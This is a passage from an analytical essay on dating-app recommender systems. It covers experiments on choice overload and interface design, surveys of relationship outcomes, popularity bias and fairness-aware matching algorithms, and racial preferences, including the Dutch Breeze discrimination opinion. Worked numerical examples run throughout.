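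None of these surveys recorded which profiles the apps showed each user. To isolate the ranking's effect, a company would have to give randomly chosen users a different ranking and follow them until they formed couples.

### More profiles to choose from

Experiments can isolate the effect of the number of options much more easily. A larger pool should help in principle. If each man's suitability for Maya were a random number between 0 and 1, the best of *n* men would score *n* / (*n* + 1) on average. That is 0.86 for six men, 0.97 for 31 and 0.997 for 300. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few men, and Maya gets it only if she can recognise the best man from his profile. The speed-dating evidence gives reason to doubt that she can.

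The opposing theory, choice overload, holds that too many options make people less satisfied with whatever they choose. Jonathan D'Angelo and Catalina Toma asked 152 students to pick a potential partner from either 6 or 24 profiles. A week later, those who chose from 24 were less satisfied with their choice (Medical Xpress, 2017). The least satisfied were those who chose from 24 and were allowed to change their minds.

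Two newer experiments found the opposite. Junwen Hu and David Markowitz had 193 single adults in one experiment and 342 in the other choose from either 6 or 31 profiles. Dolan (2026) reports in *More choices on dating apps actually increase commitment, new study suggests* that people with 31 options were more eager to pursue the person they chose, felt more compatible with them, and did not become pickier.

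Both results could be right. Hu and Markowitz measured enthusiasm straight after the choice, while D'Angelo and Toma waited a week, by which time people may have begun to think about the profiles they had turned down. Participants in the newer experiments also had to choose one person from a single page, whereas a swiping app never requires users to stop looking.

Pronk and Denissen (2020), in *A Rejection Mind-Set*, imitated swiping more closely by showing heterosexual single people aged 18 to 30 one photograph at a time. In one experiment, 315 people accepted or rejected pictures of imaginary partners. In another, 158 people, mostly Dutch students, judged each other's real photographs and received the email addresses of their matches. In both, the chance of accepting a photo fell by 29% between the first and the last. The average drop over three experiments was 27%. Women's chance of a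 match fell by 70% over the session, while men's did not change significantly.

The pictures in the first experiment came in random order, so the later ones were no less attractive. In a third experiment, people grew less satisfied with the pictures as they went on and less confident that anyone would accept them. Pronk and Denissen call this a rejection mindset. A more ordinary explanation is that people start out generous and raise their standards as they learn who is available. Rejecting more people would then be sensible, and it need not lead to a worse partner. The number of pictures also seems to matter less than the theory implies, since people assigned to see 90 did not accept a significantly different share from those assigned to see 45.

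The experiments do show that a profile's position affects how likely it is to be liked. Maya is more likely to like Omar if he comes up third than if he comes up fortieth, so a recommender can influence her choices even if she looks at every profile it has for her.

Jessica Fong changed only what users of a dating platform believed about the dating pool, by telling them how many men and women were nearby. INFORMS's *Online Dating Sites* (2024) reports that users became more selective when they learned of more potential partners and less selective when they learned of more rivals. In *Effects of Market Size and Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2024), Fong also reports that a larger number of potential partners made users less likely to take part at all.

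### Hiding and revealing interest

Small interface features can change how many matches people get and with whom. Many older dating sites let users see who had visited their profile. Bapna, Ramaprasad and colleagues (2018), in *One-Way Mirrors in Online Dating*, tested the effect of hiding these visits. They gave a random half of 100,000 new users of a large North American site a month of anonymous browsing, normally a paid feature.

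The anonymous users were less inhibited. They viewed more profiles and were more likely to look at people of their own sex or another race. But they ended up with 14% fewer matches, according to Higher Ed Dive (2016), and their matches were no better. Women lost the most. Bapna and colleagues explain that a visible visit is a weak signal of interest that invites the other person to write first. Women on the site seldom made the first move, so they depended more on these signals.

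The experiment assigned the feature at random, so selection cannot explain the difference. This isolates the effect of one part of the interface, but the experiment follows people only as far as a match. Users who looked at more people matched with fewer, so browsing is a poor guide to outcomes.

In a later experiment, some users could see for free whether a potential partner was interested in them, a feature that normally required payment. Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025) report that these users matched with people less similar to themselves. This supports the idea that search frictions cause some sorting, and it is better evidence than a simulation can give. It also means that an app can change who pairs with whom without changing its ranking.

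### How the relationships turn out

The best-known favorable study of online dating, by John Cacioppo and colleagues (2013), covered 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. Those who had met online reported slightly happier marriages and were slightly less likely to have divorced. *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2025) found that people who had met online were less happy with their relationships. It surveyed 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries, 16% of whom had met their partners online, and compared couples who had got together since 2010.

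The measured differences between people who met their partners online and those who met offline were very small. After adjustment for age, gender, social status and length of relationship, average satisfaction was 4.20 out of 5 for those who had met online and 4.28 for those who had met offline. The gaps in intimacy, passion and commitment were 0.06 to 0.08.

Kowal and colleagues also report the gap in satisfaction as 0.43 standard deviations, which would make it much more important, but the true figure is at most about 0.2. A gap of 0.08 equals 0.43 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is about 0.19. People answered in whole numbers, and whole-number answers that average 4.2 have a standard deviation of at least 0.4, even if everyone picks 4 or 5.

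Selection could easily produce a gap of this size in either direction. Kowal and colleagues found that people of lower social status were more likely to have met their partner online, whereas Hwang and colleagues found that high earners in the United States were more likely to use online dating. In Thomas's survey, divorced and middle-aged people more often met online. A divorced person may bring children, debts or caution to a new relationship however it began. Statistical adjustment can account for age and status, but not for personality or reasons for dating, which these surveys did not measure. Surveys of current couples also miss those who have already separated. If unhappy couples who met online split up sooner than others, such surveys will overstate the happiness of couples who met online.

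The two studies also cover different periods. Cacioppo and colleagues looked at American marriages from a time when most online daters used websites, while many of the newer couples met after swiping apps became common. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the shift from websites to apps explains the reversal, but they asked only whether people had met online, so they cannot test this with their data.

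The survey by Hwang and colleagues offers a better comparison because it compared each person's relationships that began online with those that began offline. It found no significantly higher rate of break-up for the online ones. However, a person's circumstances can change between relationships, and people may misremember how long old ones lasted. Hwang and colleagues also cite Jung and Lusher, who found more divorce and separation in states with more searches for Tinder. Tinder may have made it easier for married people to meet someone else, so this finding doesn't show that couples who met on the app are more likely to separate.

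Same-sex couples are largely missing from this research, although most new ones in the United States meet online. The simulations by Hitsch and colleagues paired men with women, and Pronk and Denissen recruited only heterosexual people. Kowal and colleagues found no significant difference by sexual orientation, but their sample included just 297 gay and lesbian respondents, about six per country. Their study is also the only one of these to reach far beyond rich countries, but it recruited through online panels, which leave out people without internet access. In Ghana, 7% of respondents with partners had met them online, which is about nine people if the Ghanaian sample was of average size.

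## Do recommenders make attention more unequal?

Attention on dating apps is very uneven. Some of this inequality would exist without any software, because people partly agree about who is attractive. A recommender can reduce or increase the inequality, depending on how much exposure it gives the people many users find attractive.

### The desirability hierarchy

The best-known measurement comes from *Aspirational Pursuit of Mates in Online Dating Markets* (2018), by the sociologist Elizabeth Bruch and the physicist Mark Newman. They studied messages between heterosexual users of a free dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle in January 2014. The most popular user, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504 messages that month, or about one every half-hour.

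Bruch and Newman also wanted to know who attracted popular users, so they scored users with PageRank, the formula Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Each person's score comes from the people who write to them, and each sender's score is split equally among everyone they write to. Suppose Tom and Omar each receive one message, Tom's from Maya, who has heard from ten men, and Omar's from Nina, who has heard from one. If those men have equal scores and each wrote to two women, and Maya and Nina wrote to no one else, Tom scores higher than Omar.

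Everyone starts with a score of 1. After one round, Maya has 10 × ½ = 5 and Nina has ½, while Tom and Omar still have 1 each. In the next round, Maya's 5 goes to Tom and Nina's ½ goes to Omar, so Tom's score is ten times Omar's although each man received one message. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing, and it gives everyone a small fixed amount so that nobody ends up with zero.

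By this measure, both men and women wrote to people who were on average about 25% more desirable than themselves. The higher they aimed, the less likely they were to get a reply, although Bruch said at the time that 21% of people who wrote to someone out of their league got one. Aiming high also concentrates attention on the most desirable users, because they get messages from people at every level below them, while the least desirable have nobody below them to write to them.

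A single score hides niche appeal. If fifty women adore Omar and all the others pass, he may score about the same as a man whom everyone finds acceptable, although their prospects are quite different. In a 2019 follow-up study, Bruch and Newman found that messaging patterns divided each city's users into submarkets, mainly by age and ethnicity, so users were not all competing with one another.

The score also reflects only first impressions, whereas attraction among Joel and colleagues' speed-daters depended more on the particular pair than on general desirability. Users could write only to people whose profiles they had seen. If the site showed popular profiles to more people, the hierarchy reflected how the site ordered profiles as well as its users' taste.

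### How a ranking can reinforce itself

A recommender that ranks people by popularity can create a feedback loop. Likes raise a user's score, a higher score brings more exposure, and more exposure brings more likes. How much this widens the gap in attention between users depends on the recommender's design.

Suppose Tom and Omar are equally appealing, so that 30% of the women who see either man like him. The app shows each of them to ten women, and by luck Tom gets four likes and Omar gets two. If the app then divides 90 more views between them in proportion to their likes, Tom gets 60 views and Omar gets 30, which lead to roughly 18 and 9 more likes. Tom now has about 22 likes and Omar about 11, so Tom keeps the two-to-one lead he got by luck. If the app instead gives all 90 views to the man with more likes, Tom ends up with about 31 likes and Omar still has two.

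Ranking by likes per view would help, but only if the app keeps showing Omar. When the two men share the new views, Tom has 22 likes from 70 views (31%) and Omar has 11 from 40 (28%), so the app correctly ranks them as about equally appealing. When Tom gets all the new views, he has 31 likes from 100 views (31%) and Omar still has 2 from 10 (20%). Omar looks less appealing, so the app stops showing him and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

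Real recommenders also predict individual taste, which weakens the loop, but they learn from records that earlier rankings have skewed. Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno (2025), in *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching*, tried to correct such records by giving more weight to pairs the system rarely showed. A pair's result counts ten times if the pair had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing, and twice if the chance was 1 in 2.

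The Gini coefficient measures inequality of exposure, from 0 if everyone gets the same amount to 1 if one person gets everything. On artificial data in which popular users were deliberately shown too often, the correction reduced the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.54 and raised the share of users who appeared in at least one top-ten list from 50% to 76%. On two real networks, one of scientific co-authors and one of people who trusted each other's product reviews, the coefficient fell by less than 0.02. Accuracy improved slightly in all three tests.

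The artificial data show that the correction can work when the researchers build in the distortion themselves. The real networks may have contained less distortion, or the estimates of how often each pair appeared may have been poor. None of the data came from a dating app. The method can't help a pair that the system never shows, so an app using it would have to show some profiles at random.

### Popular users on a Korean platform

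In *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (2024), Çeldir, Cho and Hwang looked for this bias in the records of a major South Korean platform. Çeldir's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023), gives a fuller account. The platform recommends two people a day to each user, on cards with one photo and a few facts. The user can open a card to see the full profile and then send a message, which the other person can accept or ignore. Users also rate each other's attractiveness from 1 to 5.

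The data covered about 199,000 men and 40,000 women over 15 months. One extra point in a user's average rating was associated with 64% more recommendations, after adjustment for sex, age, region and several other traits. The adjustment did not include how often people logged in, which may explain some of the difference. But users' choices on the day can't explain it directly, because the platform picks the two cards.

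The platform earns money when people open cards and send messages, whether or not anyone replies. To find out which recommendations this makes profitable, Çeldir and his co-authors modelled the platform as a game in three stages. The platform first decides what share of the women it recommends to men are popular. Each man then decides whether a message is worth its price, given how much he likes the woman, how likely she is to accept it and what other options he has. Finally, the women decide which messages to accept, and they become choosier as they receive more.

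Let *q* be the extra attractiveness of popular women and *α* the degree to which it makes them choosier, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A platform that maximises revenue favours popular women whenever

*α* < 2 / (2*q* + 1).

If *q* is 0.5 or less, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the platform favours popular women at any *α* below 1. If *q* is 0.8, it favours them until *α* reaches 0.77. Above 0.77, the platform earns more by showing other women, because so many men expect a rejection and don't write. Crowding also reduces the bias, because men are less willing to pay to write to someone whose inbox is full.

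A platform that maximised matches would have to consider whether people accept the messages. The researchers compared the two goals by training a model on the real records to predict who would open, write and accept, then simulating 15 months of recommendations. "Popular" here means rated above the average for one's sex, as 45% of the women and 43% of the men were.

| What the simulated recommender maximised | Popular share of women shown to men | Popular share of men shown to women | Messages | Matches |
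|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 69% | 68% | 661,332 | 126,088 |
| Matches | 52% | 66% | 551,485 | 157,288 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 45% | 43% | 278,970 | 52,203 |

An algorithm that maximised revenue produced 20% more messages than one that maximised matches, but the second produced 25% more matches. Nearly all the extra matches came from showing men a different mix of women. Popular women were 70% more selective than other women, so many of the messages they received did not lead to matches. Popular men were only 19% more selective than other men, and both algorithms favoured them about equally.

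Çeldir concludes from the poor results of recommending people at random that some bias against unpopular users can increase both revenue and people's chances of finding a partner. The comparison doesn't show this, because random recommendations ignore individual taste as well as popularity, and would lose matches even if everyone were equally popular. A better test would give popular and unpopular users equal exposure per person and still pick the most suitable people within each group. Among women, the match-maximising recommender came fairly close to equal exposure, and it produced the most matches. Among men, it heavily favoured the popular ones. However, the simulation seems to have kept each woman's chance of accepting a message the same however many she received, which would make any recommender that concentrates attention look better than it is.

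### A field experiment in Taiwan

Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, tested a recommender designed to distribute recommendations more equally. They randomly assigned a Taiwanese dating platform's registered users to the new recommender or to one of two control groups. Like an ordinary recommender, the new one learns from each user's likes, but it then adjusts for demand. It uses an economic model of marriage in which a person becomes harder to match with as more people want them.

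Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, set out one version of this calculation. It gives each pair a score based on both people's interest, and then multiplies the score by a factor for each person. If total demand for a person is *D*, the factor is

√(1 + (*D*/2)²) − *D*/2.

If demand is 1 for Omar and 3 for Tom, Omar's factor is 0.62 and Tom's is 0.30. Tom therefore ranks above Omar only for women whose original score with Tom is more than about twice their score with Omar. Each person's demand depends on other people's factors, so the calculation repeats until the numbers stabilize.

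*Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (NTU Highlights, 2023), a summary from National Taiwan University, reports that a new recommender showed a larger share of the women on the platform and eliminated the "superstars" who appeared on a great many lists. Men who sent likes were also more likely to get one back. The recommender produced the most matches, "more than 1.2 times more" than the control groups, which could mean just over 20% more matches or more than twice as many.

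This is the best evidence that a recommender can concentrate attention more than necessary. Random assignment rules out keener users as the explanation for the new recommender's results. But all three groups shared one dating pool. If the new recommender did well by showing men women whom the other algorithms rarely recommended, its advantage might shrink once everyone used it, because those women would no longer be short of attention.

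### Fairness as a goal

Newer methods build fairness into what the recommender maximises. Suppose Maya and Nina will each see one profile, either Tom's or Omar's. Maya's chance of a match is 0.6 with Tom and 0.3 with Omar, and Nina's is 0.5 with Tom and 0.2 with Omar. The app has four options:

| Maya sees | Nina sees | Tom's expected matches | Omar's expected matches | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
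| Tom | Tom | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Tom | Omar | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Omar | Tom | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Omar | Omar | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Showing Tom to both women gives the most matches but leaves Omar with none. An alternative is to maximise the product of the two men's expected matches, which economists call Nash social welfare. The product is zero if either man gets nothing, and doubling a small number raises it as much as doubling a large one, so maximising it favours people who have little without requiring equality. Here the product is highest under the third option, which shows Omar to Maya and Tom to Nina. Total expected matches fall by 0.3, or 27%, and Maya bears the whole loss.

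Tomita and Yokoyama apply this idea to ranked lists for both sexes. Their method improves the women's lists while holding the men's fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until the lists settle. They measure unfairness by counting cases of envy. Omar envies Tom if he would expect more matches from Tom's positions on the women's lists than from his own.

The fair method loses more matches when people agree more about who is attractive. In simulated markets of 75 users on one side and 50 on the other, with purely individual tastes, it produced 136.0 expected matches, compared with 136.4 for a method designed to maximise matches. When general popularity made up 80% of each preference, the fair method produced 79.6 expected matches, 12% fewer than the other method's 90.5.

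The loss was larger with preferences estimated from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform. The fair method produced 90.4 expected matches compared with 111.4, or 19% fewer, while cases of envy fell from 765 to 45. Envy was already rare, since 765 is only about 1% of the possible cases. But the fair method also distributed matches more evenly, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.52 to 0.38 for one sex and from 0.60 to 0.48 for the other. It also produced far more matches than ranking people only by the viewer's own taste, which ignores reciprocity and produced 60.1. Tomita and Yokoyama's method has a setting that trades fairness against matches, so a platform could choose a compromise.

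Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, objects to making anyone's recommendations worse to benefit others, as the product rule did to Maya. He argues that users can see their own lists, and that unattractive or hopeless suggestions will put them off the platform. His algorithm, MODE, gives each user the list that is best for that user, given everyone else's lists. It still reduces crowding somewhat, because crowding lowers the user's own chances. Suppose Nina is certain to like Tom, and he looks at her like first and looks at a second one only 40% of the time. Maya's chance with him falls from 0.6 to 0.24, so Omar, at 0.3, becomes her best option.

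MODE recalculates all the lists in rounds until they stop changing. If the lists start to repeat, it keeps the set with the most expected matches. In simulations based on about 1,000 users of each sex from a large dating platform, it produced over 10% more expected matches than any other method that gives each user one fixed list. With 200 users of each sex, two methods that randomise the lists did slightly better, but they were too slow to run on the larger group.

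Tomita does not report how evenly MODE distributes exposure, and the method does not guarantee unpopular users any exposure. If Tom had time to look at every like, MODE would show him to both women and Omar to neither. No published study has tested MODE or the Nash method on a live app.

### A cap on attention

The total number of matches may be the wrong measure, because if Tom matches with both Maya and Nina, he probably can't pursue both. Suppose only one match per man counts. Showing Tom to both women then gives an average of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 matches that count. Showing Omar to Maya and Tom to Nina also gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so including Omar doesn't lower the average.

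*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on CoupLink, a Japanese dating app that has had over 1.5 million users. The app's existing recommender scores each pair by multiplying four predicted probabilities: that the man will log in, that he will like the woman, that she will log in, and that she will like him back. It then shows each man the women with the highest scores, with minor adjustments for crowding. The new version goes through all possible pairs from the highest score down and adds the woman to the man's list unless the list is full or she has reached a cap of 1.5 expected matches a day. The cap affects only the most sought-after women.

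In a simulation with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, the cap reduced total matches by 21%. Assuming that each woman pursues one of her matches each day, the number of matches pursued rose by 7%. The share of women with at least one match on a given day rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, but the same share for men fell from 4.9% to 4.0%. Whether the cap helps men overall therefore depends on how little a match is worth to a man when the woman has several others.

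For two weeks in January 2026, CoupLink used the cap in the Kanto region, which includes Tokyo, and kept the old recommender in Kansai and Tokai. Women in Kanto received more likes on average, but total matches and matches that count showed no clear change, and messaging declined slightly. Sekiya and colleagues then excluded the top 0.1% of daily records, which belonged to women who received many likes but had few conversations. In the remaining records, matches that count increased, and so did women's chance of having a match.

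These results describe most users but leave out the women who lost attention because of the cap, so they don't show that the cap improved the app overall. The researchers call their significance tests only suggestive because they had two areas to compare.

### Do users choose the inequality?

A company could argue that its users create the inequality, since nobody makes women prefer Tom to Omar. The users Bruch and Newman studied chose to write to people more desirable than themselves, and an app that hid those people would override its customers' wishes. On the Japanese data, the fair method also reduced expected matches by almost a fifth. Maya might reasonably object if the app showed her Omar instead of Tom in order to be fair to Omar.

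This argument is strongest when people agree about who is attractive, because an app that gives everyone equal exposure must then show many users people they like less. But a ranking can also turn a small difference in appeal into a large difference in exposure. If 31% of women like Tom and 30% like Omar, an app that ranks men by those rates puts Tom above Omar on every list.

The experiment by Yoo and colleagues showed that users' choices also depend on what the app tells them. A woman who likes Tom's profile might prefer Omar's if she knew that two hundred others had already written to Tom. In Taiwan, a recommender that took such competition into account produced more matches with less inequality, so at least some of the concentration there was not necessary to give users what they wanted.

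An app could measure how much of the inequality comes from its ranking by giving a small share of views to profiles chosen at random. Suppose Tom gets three times as many likes per random view as Omar but thirty times as many views overall. Users' taste explains a threefold difference, and the ranking has added a further tenfold difference in exposure. The random views would also give an unlucky newcomer a second chance.

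The Korean study's researchers want dating platforms to be more open about how their algorithms work, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Users would learn more from a comparison of this kind than from a list of ranking factors. The best evidence so far about how ranking distributes attention comes from heterosexual users in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. Tinder and Hinge do not appear to have published anything comparable.

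## Should an app learn and repeat racial preferences?

On dating apps, how much attention people get varies with their race as well as their looks. A recommender trained on likes will learn this pattern and may show people from some groups less often, even if the company never records anyone's race.

### What messages and replies show

Much of the American evidence comes from one large dating website. In *Mate Selection in Cyberspace* (2013), Ken-Hou Lin and Jennifer Lundquist analysed messages between its heterosexual users from 2003 to 2010. Men and women both wrote mainly to people of their own race. Replies followed a hierarchy, with women answering men of their own race or of a group with higher social status, and non-Black men answering women of every group except Black women. Education did not explain the pattern, because white graduates were more likely to write to a white person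 without a degree than to a Black person with one.

Lin and Lundquist later wrote *The Dating Divide* (2021) with the sociologist Celeste Curington. They combine records from a mainstream dating site with more than 75 interviews, according to UMass Amherst, and argue that the anonymity of online dating amplifies racism. They describe Black users who spend hours on the apps and feel invisible to everyone else.

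OkCupid published similar figures for 2009 to 2014. *Dating Through the Filters* (Nader, 2021) summarises them as showing that users generally preferred their own race. Men of every group except Black men rated Black women lower than other women, and women of other races gave Black and Asian men lower ratings. These records are all more than a decade old, and most predate swiping apps.

### What a low reply rate can mean

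Message counts reflect users' tastes, but also the make-up of the pool, the replies users expect and the profiles the site shows them. Nader cites a finding that Black users were ten times more likely to contact white users than the reverse. Suppose a site is 90% white and 10% Black, and everyone messages people at random. Black users would send 90% of their messages to white users, and white users would send 10% of theirs to Black users, a ninefold difference without any racial preference.

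Expected rejection is harder to separate from taste. If Maya doesn't write to Omar, she may not be interested, or she may think he won't answer. The sociologist Kevin Lewis studied about 126,000 OkCupid users over two and a half months in 2010. Popular Science's *How Racist Is Online Dating?* reports that they were more willing to answer someone of another race than to write first. Someone who receives a message knows the sender is interested, so this suggests some people stay within their own race because they expect rejection outside it. But the study covered only heterosexual users of one fairly progressive site, and it did not include the text of the messages, so some replies may have been refusals.

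Hitsch and colleagues found no sign of such caution on the site they studied in Boston and San Diego. They tested whether less attractive users avoided the most attractive ones, which did not directly address fear of rejection by another race. They did report strong same-race preferences in *Mate Preferences*. The site had no recommender, and the researchers knew which profiles each person had viewed, so a biased ranking could not have produced those preferences. Men's choices matched the racial preferences they stated, but women's did not. An app that followed women's stated preferences would therefore rank men differently from one that followed women's behaviour.

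### How software learns race without recording it

Collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, can sort people by race using nothing but likes. Suppose Maya is equally drawn to Black and white men, and has so far liked one man, Carl, who is Black. Of the other women who liked Carl, 80% are Black and 20% are white. The app is choosing between two men for her next suggestion. Marcus, who is Black, was liked by 60% of those Black women and 20% of those white women. For Adam, who is white, the figures are 30% and 50%. Among all the women who liked Carl, the share who liked Marcus is

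0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%.

Adam's share is 34%, so Maya sees Marcus first. If she had first liked a man whose admirers were 80% white, and their tastes had followed the same pattern, the shares would have been 28% for Marcus and 46% for Adam, and that one like would have changed which race she saw first.

Maya's later behaviour seems to confirm the guess. If eight of the next ten men she sees are Black and two are white, and she likes half of each group, she gives four likes to Black men and one to a white man. Software that counts likes but ignores views will infer a strong preference that she does not have.

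The dating app Coffee Meets Bagel did something similar on purpose. Some users who had stated no ethnic preference complained that it suggested only people of their own ethnicity. The company replied that such users still tended to prefer their own group, perhaps subconsciously, so it suggested people who also strongly preferred that group. As Nader points out, the app relied on a prediction from other people's behaviour over what the user had said.

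Its prediction may well have been right on average, and it probably produced more matches. But an average is a poor reason to overrule someone who has said that ethnicity doesn't matter to them.

### Ethnicity filters

A filter, such as Hinge's ethnicity setting, applies users' stated preferences and can hide a whole group from them. *Not Just a Preference* (Ma and Gajos, 2022) recounts that Grindr, an app mainly for gay and bisexual men, pledged in 2020, after Black Lives Matter protests, to remove its ethnicity filter.

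The best argument for filters is that they help minority users find partners of their own race. On an app where 10% of profiles are Black, a Black woman who wants to consider 20 Black men must look through about 200 profiles without a filter. Ma and Gajos note that some Black people prefer Black partners to avoid racism, which is a different motive from wanting to exclude a stigmatised group. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021) acknowledges that removing a filter can make the partners people want harder to find.

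But the same filter lets members of the majority hide minority users, who lose far more exposure than majority users do. If half of the white users on that app filter out Black profiles and half of the Black users filter out white profiles, Black users are hidden from 45% of all users and white users from 5%. An app could offer the filter only to minority users, but it would have to record ethnicity and treat people differently because of it.

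### The Breeze opinion

Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month, has no ethnicity filter. It shows each person a few profiles a day and prompts people who match to arrange a date without chatting first. Users who get poor suggestions can't keep swiping to find better ones, so the recommender matters more than it does on Tinder.

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes in detail how Breeze came to suspect its own software of discrimination. Some users had complained that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity, and Breeze's own check suggested that the app showed dark-skinned people less often. In 2023, the company asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's anti-discrimination authority, whether it could adjust the recommender.

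Breeze's explanation was that most of its users were light-skinned and that people tend to prefer their own ethnicity. This can put a minority at a disadvantage even if every group is equally inclined to favour its own. Suppose 90% of users are white and 10% are Black, and everyone likes 40% of profiles from their own group and 20% from the other. The average white profile gets likes from

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%

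of viewers, and the average Black profile from 22%. A recommender that favours generally popular profiles will rank white users higher, even for Black viewers, who like Black profiles twice as often.

The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no access to ethnicity or photographs. It did find indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice put one ethnic group at a disadvantage. It said that users were free to have ethnic preferences but that Breeze was not allowed to amplify them. The company was therefore allowed and required to correct the effect. The Institute did not consider this positive discrimination, because the correction would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one.

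The opinion is advisory and rests on Breeze's assumptions, which the Institute accepted without a statistical analysis. The Institute did not decide whether the discrimination was illegal, because Breeze had not tried to justify it. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have justified it by showing that the algorithm was an effective and necessary way to match people. They also point out that the opinion leaves unclear whether an app may reproduce users' preferences without amplifying them.

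The answer affects how an app should measure discrimination. Demographic parity requires equal average exposure for each group, while equity allows exposure in proportion to merit. If merit means popularity, Black users in the example above could receive 22/38, or 58%, of the exposure that white users get. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider equity a poor fit for dating because it implies that ethnic groups differ in merit.

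Demographic parity also has a serious weakness, because an app can satisfy it while being completely segregated. If each of 90 white users saw five white profiles and each of ten Black users saw five Black profiles, profiles in both groups would average five views, but users would have reason to complain about the lack of diversity. An app would therefore also need to check the race of the profiles each group sees.

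European privacy law makes either check difficult, because it generally bans companies from processing data on ethnicity. Breeze could ask users for explicit consent, but those who agreed might not be typical. The EU's AI Act allows developers to use such data to correct bias in high-risk systems, but dating apps are not in that category. Breeze could instead reduce popularity bias for everyone. This requires no ethnicity data, but it would remove only the disadvantage that popularity bias causes. Breeze could also attract a more varied membership. It used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have deterred some Muslims, but it now lets users choose another place.

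### Whose preferences should the ranking follow?

The argument for leaving racial preferences alone has three premises:

1. Nobody owes anyone a date, so people may turn someone down for any reason, even a bad one.
2. If people may turn down profiles one at a time, they may ask software to do it for them in advance.
3. A company that interferes puts its own judgement in place of theirs in an intimate matter.

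An app should therefore follow its users' preferences, including racial ones.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the Dutch opinion accepts it as a matter of law. The second is weaker because a refusal affects one person who has had a chance to make an impression, while a filter or ranking excludes people the user has never seen. The argument also applies only to preferences that users have expressed, so it doesn't justify inferring Maya's racial preferences from other women's likes, and it counts against what Coffee Meets Bagel did.

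The best-known argument for intervention comes from Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Desire*, who reviewed the design of popular American dating and hookup apps. The argument, with some support from later work, runs roughly as follows:

1. Society and the design of the app partly shape racial preferences.
2. An app must put profiles in some order and choose which categories users can search by, so it influences choices whatever it does.
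3. Racial separation in relationships contributes to segregation and unequal incomes.
4. An app can change its design without taking away anyone's freedom to say no.

Apps should therefore avoid designs that reinforce racial divisions. According to Lefkowitz (2018), the researchers proposed replacing racial categories with other ways for people to describe themselves, posting messages against discrimination, and writing algorithms that do not discriminate. An algorithm could, for example, guarantee some racial diversity in its suggestions.

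To support the first premise, Ma and Gajos cite a study of gay men in which 97% of Asian participants, 90% of Latino participants and 88% of Black participants said they preferred white partners. Independent personal tastes would be unlikely to produce such agreement. In *The Dating Dupe*, a critique of Curington, Lundquist and Lin's book, Horowitz (2023) objects to treating desire as entirely a product of society and dating discrimination as simply racism. However, the premise requires only that society has some influence on desire.

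A better objection is that a preference can come from society and still be a person's own. Upbringing also influences whether people want a religious or educated partner, and few would want an app to correct those preferences. Ma and Gajos reply that race is different because laws and institutions have segregated people by race and not by attractiveness. That history gives an app a reason to avoid adding to the harm, but it may not give it the right to change what its users want.

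Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the app. On Tinder, Maya can pass on an unwanted suggestion and see another immediately. On Breeze, each suggestion uses up one of the few she gets each day, so a diversity rule burdens her more. The change may also harm minority users if the app shows them to people who are likely to reject or insult them. A reciprocal score would reduce that risk but also bring back some of the racial pattern in past likes.

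These arguments conflict mainly over users who want partners of a particular race. Both support taking users at their word when they say they have no preference. An app can do this without overriding anyone's choice by showing these users a varied selection and judging their taste by likes per view.

### Whether a different design changes choices

Lewis found that people who answered a message from someone of another race became more open to such contact in the near term, according to UC San Diego. However, the messages were not randomly assigned, and the people who answered may already have been more open than those who did not.

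Ma and Gajos ran a randomised experiment on a simulated dating site with 1,907 unpaid volunteers. Each person judged 15 invented profiles (five Asian, five Black and five white) with computer-generated faces rated similarly attractive. The researchers compared white and Black profiles that fitted the person's stated wishes equally well. Choosing only the white profile counted as 1, choosing only the Black one as −1, and treating both alike as 0.

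Among people who said afterwards that race had not been important, the average bias was 0.043 with an ordinary swipe design, equivalent to white profiles winning about four more pairs in every hundred than Black profiles did. The average fell to 0.012 when the site showed answers to questions before the name and photograph. Men's average fell from 0.09 to 0.03, while women showed no average bias under either design. Both Black and white profiles received more likes under the new order.

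The researchers report that the change did not affect people who said race was important. But they estimated about as large an effect for this group as for the others. With fewer than half as many observations, the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. The experiment tested the order of information within a profile, not the order of profiles, so it shows that design can slightly influence racial bias but does not show that a different ranking would.

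Evidence about ranking comes mostly from simulation. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* modelled a society in which a dating platform could restrict filters or change its matching algorithm. Many of the changes had little effect on the number of long-term interracial relationships, and the results depended on the model's assumptions about the surrounding society.

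A real test would randomly show half of the users who state no racial preference a more varied selection of profiles, then compare the two groups' likes per view, replies and dates. Breeze is unusually well placed to run one because it arranges the dates itself, but it would first need a lawful way to learn its users' ethnicity.

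## Does an app earn more by keeping people single?

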